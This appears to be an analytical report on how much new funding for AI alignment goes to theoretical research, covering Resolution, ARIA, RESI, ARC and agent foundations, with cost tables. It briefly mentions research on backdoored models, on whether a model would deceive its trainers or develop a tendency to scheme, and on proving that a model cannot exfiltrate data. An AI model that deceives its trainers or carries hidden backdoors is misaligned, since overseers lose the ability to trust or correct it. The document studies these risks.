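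Resolution accepts that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. In June it judged that AI systems were much worse at this than the best human researchers, though the systems have improved quickly since. Irving also told 80,000 Hours that alignment's central concepts still have gaps. He is somewhat hopeful because the field is young and few people have tried to find better concepts. Research on personas, for example, is only a year or two old.

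### Mistakes that are hard to catch

Resolution refers readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for a detailed discussion of how the plan could fail. One worry is that even AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone will make mistakes in work that depends on research judgement, where people find mistakes hardest to catch.

Such mistakes weaken the argument from two filters. In the example above, suppose half of the 99 bad ideas that survive the experiment rest on a poor definition that the proof also uses. About 54 bad ideas would then pass both filters, and only 13% of the survivors would be good. Such a shared flaw is quite likely if the same AI system writes the definition, the proof and the experiment.

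Resolution plans to have models from different developers check each other's work, and to rely on experienced people to choose research directions. At first, people and AI systems will build up results together, much as programmers now work with coding agents. Experiments may expose some bad definitions, for instance if a model that meets the formal definition of honesty is caught lying. But experiments on today's models can't expose a definition that fails only for much more capable ones.

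These precautions are sensible, but nobody has yet shown that they are enough. Resolution itself isn't confident that automation will work in time. The case for theory is strongest where people agree on the definitions, as with the open problems on debate that the UK institute published.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, debated Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. The LessWrong member gustaf wrote up the event in *Transcript* (2026). Each debater began by stating beliefs that the other might reject, and they raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or any close to them, could not align a superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

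They agree more about the danger than this suggests. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI development should slow down now, and ideally should have done so already. He also said that nobody will be able to specify a superintelligence's goals exactly before it is too late, so he expects alignment to fail if it requires that precision.

He hopes that developers don't have to get a model exactly right. They will increasingly use each model to help train the next, and a model that is close enough to good might correct some of its successor's faults, so that errors shrink with each generation. For example, if each generation had 80% of the previous one's error, about 11% would remain after ten generations, but at 120% the error would grow about sixfold.

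Experiments could help settle which of these is closer to the truth. Irving suggests training a small model many times, saving perhaps 1,000 intermediate versions, and mapping the points where training can branch towards good or bad behaviour. Developers might use such a map to decide where to intervene. But it couldn't show that a superintelligence would branch in the same places, so it would be unlikely to persuade someone who expects new problems to appear only at that level. Irving expects a sharp change there, and says that hope "is not like a lot of probability".

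Both men would also find it useful if theoretical research found only obstacles. Resolution gives this as a reason for staying outside the AI companies, since an independent group can be more vocal about bad news.

### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, focuses on definitions. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. RESI wants AI systems that are safe by design, with safety properties specified in advance and guarantees that people can analyse before deployment. It will use AI throughout its work, including to suggest ideas, attack definitions and write proofs.

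Its model is cryptography. People once invented ciphers, waited for someone to break them and patched the holes. In the early 1980s Goldwasser and Silvio Micali helped to change this by defining what a secure cipher is. A modern version of the definition uses a game:

1. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length, such as "north" and "south".
2. The sender tosses a coin to pick one, and encrypts it.
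3. The attacker sees the result and guesses which message it was.

The cipher is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can correctly guess which of two messages was encrypted noticeably more than half the time. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message. If the system always encrypts "north" in the same way, the attacker can encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext, so a secure system has to use randomness. The definition ruled out designs that had looked reasonable.

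The analogy works well for some AI problems. Goldwasser's work on models that prove their answers applies interactive proofs to an untrusted system. Impossibility results carry over too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues, proves one about hidden backdoors. RESI also plans to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine models, tools and institutions. Cryptographers know this problem well because secure components can form an insecure system.

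It works less well for harm in general, because nobody can define a harmful plan as precisely as a cryptographer can specify the message to hide. People also want an AI system to act for them in the world, so they can't make it safe just by restricting what it learns, whereas a cipher only has to keep an attacker out.

Cryptographic guarantees also rest on the assumption that specific problems are hard, which experts have tested by trying and failing to solve them for decades. Researchers have no similarly tested assumption about how neural networks generalise. A large quantum computer would still break the most widely used public-key systems, and engineers are replacing them in advance. People might get no such warning that an assumption about a superintelligence is false.

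Time is another difficulty. Goldwasser and Micali's definition came six years after public-key cryptography was first publicly proposed in 1976, and Irving expects to have at most half that long. RESI replies that AI tools will speed up the work and that partial results can improve current systems. The second point is stronger, because an impossibility result can help developers avoid a bad design long before anyone finds one that works.

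The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a non-profit hosted by the Edward Charles Foundation. Its donation page lists two donors, Nick Fitz and Adrien Ecoffet, but no amounts.

### ARC and Simplex

Two older theory groups are also expanding, according to Resolution, which gives no figures for either. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on heuristic arguments. Simplex studies what neural networks represent using computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how much of a process's past someone needs to know to predict its future. ARC's head, Paul Christiano, wrote the 2018 debate proposal with Irving and Amodei and recently joined OpenAI's board. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves while AI progress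 is accelerating, which would require automated alignment research to work under the greatest time pressure.

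## How much of the new money pays for theory, and which kind

The three main funds have announced about $270 million: $160 million for Resolution, £59 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI and £27 million for the Alignment Project. Much of this pays for software, experiments and computing time, so the amount for theory depends on what counts as theory. A narrow total covers work whose main product is definitions and theorems, such as Kosoy's paper on ambiguous learning or the theorems on debate. A wide total adds verification tools and organisations that mix theory with experiments. Including the smaller funds, the narrow total is roughly $42–88 million and the wide one $220–237 million.

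### The smaller funds

The earliest of the smaller funds is the US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which invited proposals in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation with the same main donors. The NSF then awarded $10.9 million. Open Philanthropy had put $5 million into the programme, so listing that grant separately would count at least some of the money twice. The 11 projects ExecutiveGov reports on include safety-aware learning algorithms and reinforcement learning guided by a specification. Most seem aimed at algorithms rather than theorems, so at most a quarter of the money belongs in the narrow total. A second deadline in January 2024 may have led to further awards.

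DARPA (2024), the US defence research agency, asked for mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. A model may answer a question correctly but fail when someone rewords it. The goal in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* is to know when an ability will appear, when it won't, and why. According to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists would lead one half of the programme, and the other half would test their results on real models. DARPA expected to make several awards, but without a total, this report can't include the programme in either sum.

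In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a joint fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The fund is for studying the risks that arise when many agents with different owners interact (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*). University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others* lists grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier, and mentions tools for monitoring agents as well as basic research. Some of the funded work could be game theory, but most will probably be experimental.

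ARIA has a second programme, Scaling Trust, with nearly £50 million, which is meant to let AI agents negotiate securely with each other on people's behalf. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the funding call, describes the research as a move "from empirical to theory-driven guarantees". However, ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs* tell applicants that Scaling Trust is not an AI safety programme and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage.

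So far ARIA lists seven tooling teams and two theory teams for Scaling Trust. The theory teams' subjects include models that prove their own answers. At £100,000 to £3 million per team, the two theory teams would together receive between £200,000 and £6 million. Innovate UK Business Connect says up to £10 million is for an arena where AI systems compete. The programme is in the table below but not in the totals.

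LawZero and Schmidt Sciences need no separate entries for their part in these funds, because LawZero's grant is already in the Alignment Project's £27 million and Schmidt Sciences contributes to both the Alignment Project and the multi-agent fund. Money that either of them raised or spent elsewhere would mainly affect the wide total. The UK institute's Challenge Fund, which offers grants of up to £200,000, is also absent. AISI's *Grants* describes it as funding research on security and misuse, such as cyberattacks.

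### The two totals

| Fund | Announced | Committed | Period | Share for theory, narrowly defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m | $108m | From July 2026 | 25–50% (assumption) |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Nearly all | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | 6–15% |
| Alignment Project | £27m | About £27m | From 2025 | 30–50% |
| Scaling Trust | Nearly £50m | Nine teams, total unknown | From 2026 | Up to 12% so far |
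| NSF programme | $10.9m | $10.9m | From 2023 | 0–25% (assumption) |
| Multi-agent fund | Up to $10m | Unknown | From June 2026 | 0–25% (assumption) |
| AI Quantified | No total | Unknown | From 2024 | Unknown |

Based on ARIA's own budgets, Safeguarded AI's funding for theory is an estimated £3.5 million to £8.9 million. Dalrymple planned £3.5 million for the first year of theory and £1.9 million for a second phase. Fifteen of the 22 projects are still active, so a second year might have cost as much as the first. The upper figure includes that second year and the second phase.

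ARIA is spending far more on tools and their uses. It offered £14.2 million for software and user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, and later moved the £18 million from the cancelled machine-learning award to the toolkit. It has since put £22 million into its eight cybersecurity projects, an average of £2.75 million each. These sums and the planned theory budget total £59.6 million, slightly more than the whole programme's budget, without counting the early studies of applications. Either at least one part must have cost less than planned, or some of the money is counted twice.

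The range for the Alignment Project assumes that the ten projects with public descriptions are typical and that three to five of them are theoretical. Theorists need less computing power than experimenters, so their share of the money could be lower than their share of the projects. Resolution gives the fund's size as £30 million, which would raise both totals a little.

The assumption about Resolution matters most. Its announcements don't divide the grant between theory and experiment, and automation makes the division harder. Computing time counts as theory when AI agents spend it on a proof, but not when it is used to train a small test model. A theory share of a quarter to a half seems reasonable, because Resolution describes its focus as theory and automation but plans experiments in most of its research areas.

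At $1.30 to the pound, the totals in millions of dollars are:

| Fund | Narrow, low | Narrow, high | Wide, low | Wide, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 27.0 | 54.0 | 108.0 | 108.0 |
| Safeguarded AI | 4.6 | 11.6 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Alignment Project | 10.5 | 17.6 | 24.6 | 31.6 |
| NSF programme | 0 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Multi-agent fund | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | **42** | **88** | **220** | **237** |

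The wide total includes the 70–90% of Alignment Project grants that are at least partly theoretical, and all of Resolution's base grant. If Resolution receives the conditional $52 million, the wide total rises by that amount and the narrow total by $13–26 million. Adding Scaling Trust would raise the wide total by about $65 million and the narrow total by at most $8 million.

The exchange rate makes little difference. Pounds converted at about $1.29 for a July 2024 grant listed in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* and at about $1.23 for a January 2025 grant also listed in Longterm Wiki. Using the lower rate would reduce the wide total by less than $6 million.

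The wide total may still count ARIA's contribution to the Alignment Project twice, since that money may have come out of the £59 million for Safeguarded AI. The UK AI Security Institute published only OpenAI's share of the fund.

### Spending on experiments

Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research in November 2025 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Redwood's work is mostly experimental. This one grant was larger than the narrow total for all funds other than Resolution since 2023, which is $15–34 million.

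Coefficient's 2025 call for technical safety research offered about another $40 million. Unless the Redwood grant came out of that call, the two total $76 million from one donor in one year, near the top of the range for all the new theory. The $157 million that Coefficient gave to technical safety in 2025 should already include both.

The largest gap in the figures is spending by AI companies. Their safety teams cost perhaps $32 million in 2023, and there is no good public estimate for later years. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names 17 people in its entry on OpenAI, but they are only examples and one is a board member, so the list can't be used to estimate the number of staff.

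What the companies fund is clearer than how much they spend. Irving told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all seem to rely on some mix of character training (teaching a model to behave well in general), scalable oversight and monitoring. They develop these methods mainly by testing them on their own models. Resolution thinks the companies' safety research has collapsed into too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. Any growth in company spending since 2023 has therefore probably reduced theory's share of the total.

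### Growth in amount and growth in share

Funding for theory has clearly grown. The theory agendas that Gavin listed in 2023 employed fewer than fifty people, who would have cost less than $10 million a year, assuming $200,000 each. The new money for theory, counted narrowly, would add about $10–22 million a year even if the recipients took four years to spend it.

But if spending on experiments grew just as fast, the balance between theory and experiments did not change. Only a larger share for theory would reverse the earlier shift, and it is much harder to show that theory's share has grown.

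The four main AI safety funders together spent about $118 million in 2023, so theory's share was at most about 8%. That total includes policy work, so theory's share of technical research alone was probably higher.

Since then, the pool has been roughly $434–444 million, counting the funds in the second table at full size and the $203 million that Coefficient gave to technical safety in 2024 and 2025. The narrow total is 10–20% of this pool.

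That pool leaves out Coefficient's other technical grants in 2026. According to Smith, Coefficient had already given away more than twice as much across all its causes by late August as in all of 2025. If its technical safety grants also doubled, to $314 million, the pool would grow by another $206 million and theory's share would fall to 7–14%. Counting company spending would lower the share further, while counting the grants that older theory groups still receive, which the narrow total leaves out, would raise it.

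Theory's share may therefore have risen, but it may just as easily have stayed the same. The figures give no evidence that theory has regained the position it had before there were capable models to experiment on. The case for any rise depends heavily on Resolution, which accounts for more than 60% of both the low and high estimates of the narrow total. If Resolution spent only a tenth of its base grant on theory, the low estimate would drop from $42 million to $26 million.

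### How the funded questions differ from agent foundations

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI system would deceive the people who train it. Someone in agent foundations might ask which goals would give any agent a reason to deceive. In its learning theory agenda, the UK's AISI asks when a particular model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, and which training schedule might push it towards harmful behaviour. A verification team could prove that the model cannot send data outside its network, whatever its motives.

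*Agent foundations*, an essay from inside that field, treats agency as independent of what the agent is made of, so the same theory should apply to a brain, a neural network or a machine nobody has thought of yet. The essay also concedes that the field is still working out which mathematical objects to study. Most of the newly funded theory starts with something more definite: a network that learns through small adjustments, a program with source code, or a debate with fixed rules.

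A debate theorem assumes that training finds good strategies and that human judges make limited mistakes. The proof for a private network assumes that the encryption works and that the clocks are right. People can at least partly check such assumptions on existing systems, but nobody can yet check whether a superintelligence would resemble an agent that acts only on what it can prove.

Results about ideal agents won't go out of date when companies change the design of their networks, and neither will the debate theorems, which don't involve neural networks. Complexity theory is therefore closer to agent foundations than its funders' practical language suggests. The main difference is that complexity theory studies a procedure developers could use, while agent foundations studies the agent itself.

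Resolution expects its proofs to cover only toy versions of real problems, so an experiment could always add some confidence. It wants theorists to explain results, make predictions and test them on models. Agent foundations, by contrast, relies almost entirely on mathematical or philosophical methods. According to the essay, researchers there often have to explain why they have no experiments planned, and their work is a harder but necessary type of research.

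Resolution and ARIA differ most clearly in what would count as success. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a good outcome for Resolution would be for its researchers to identify an obstacle, then show with a proof and a small experiment that one training method overcomes it and another doesn't. An AI company could then try the better method on its own models. In her thesis, Ammann says that success for ARIA within the programme's lifetime would mean working examples of verified systems and a toolkit that made them possible.

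Orthogonal, a European non-profit in agent foundations, announced a much more ambitious goal at its launch, which was to solve alignment in a way that would still work for a superintelligence. Part of its plan was to find what researchers call "true names", definitions of concepts that remain right even when a powerful system optimises for them. A definition that is only nearly right could fail completely under such optimisation, whereas a partial answer would still be useful to Resolution.

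### Where the two kinds of theory meet

Kosoy's work doesn't fit neatly on either side. Her *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes a plan to prove that alignment methods work under well-defined assumptions. Resolution hopes to prove the same kind of theorem about debate. Kosoy is also studying how learners exploit the fact that the world is built from simpler parts, which might explain why neural networks generalise as they do. She also works on logical uncertainty, which is on the UK institute's agenda too.

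Her work on several agents could even be relevant to a problem in debate. The standard theorems on learning assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. If two learners play against each other, and each tries to predict the other by choosing from a list of possible programs, then each list must contain the other learner. But that learner includes its own list, which must contain the first learner. In ordinary versions of the theory, the learners end up more complicated than anything on their lists, so the assumption fails.

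Kosoy's incomplete descriptions offer a way around this problem. One such description might be "this opponent returns a favour at least 90% of the time", which can be true whatever the rest of the opponent's program does. The learner can then have a correct hypothesis without a full model of its opponent. The problem in debate training is clearly related, because each debater's opponent is also learning, but nobody has shown that Kosoy's methods would close this gap.

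Resolution is also interested in agent foundations, but it plans to apply the field's ideas to language models. This gives the ideas a supporting role in another research programme, a much smaller role than MIRI once had in mind for them.

### Whether the money reaches agent foundations

Kosoy gives the most concrete account from inside the field. Her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, consisted of her and Alexander Appel and spent about $400,000 in a year. The money came from ARIA, a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI. So MIRI still funded some of this research at another group, although it had made its own research a lower priority.

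Kosoy then asked for money on the funding site Manifund to employ a third researcher for about a year, but raised nothing. Resolution's base grant would fund a group the size of hers for 270 years.

This is one request on one website, and donors may have had reasons unrelated to the field. The large funders had not necessarily turned her down either, since ARIA had already supported her. Orthogonal was also cautious about money, and planned to hire people for work beyond its main agenda only if it could afford to. Neither case shows that money for agent foundations has fallen since 2023, but they suggest that small groups in the field were still short of money while the large funds grew.

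Resolution could change this, because its base grant includes a small budget for alignment research elsewhere. It has also promised to speak to funders on behalf of smaller organisations. Neither commitment is specific to agent foundations.

### Three readings of the figures

Resolution comes closest to arguing that the new money marks a partial reversal. It launched partly because no large alignment organisation focused on theory, and it wants to offset the companies' preference for experiments. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described its programme as a set of under-resourced research bets (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*).

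The best evidence is the change in what Coefficient paid for. In its account of early 2025, it no longer saw a shortage of useful research paradigms. In July 2026 it made its largest technical safety grant to Resolution, which thinks the companies' work is missing important paradigms. But it also funded many experiments, including some of Resolution's. ARIA has meanwhile moved the other way, putting most of its money into tools and verified software.

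None of the large funds is mainly for agent foundations. One of the 22 projects ARIA supported was on the subject, and Resolution lists it as part of game theory. The funders haven't described their choices as a rejection of agent foundations, but that interpretation fits Irving's expectation that the field will help researchers think about a solution rather than supply one.

The two kinds of theory are hard to separate. Kosoy studies learning, some of the debate theorists study ideal players, and RESI is looking for definitions that hold against any attacker, a goal similar to Orthogonal's. The most consistent difference is whether developers could use a partial result on systems they already know how to build.

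One possible explanation is that funding for theory grew because funding grew overall. Coefficient's technical safety grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, before Resolution existed. Smith reports that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. Resolution cites the growth of safety funding as a reason to be more ambitious, and expects more money from the OpenAI Foundation and from donors who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Smith cites an estimate that OpenAI's and Anthropic's stock market listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.

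This reading requires the fewest assumptions and fits the rough estimates of theory's share. It explains the timing and size of Resolution's grant better than it explains the British funds. Dalrymple published his plan in early 2024, before the boom in philanthropic money, and the UK institute chose subjects it thought other safety researchers undervalued.
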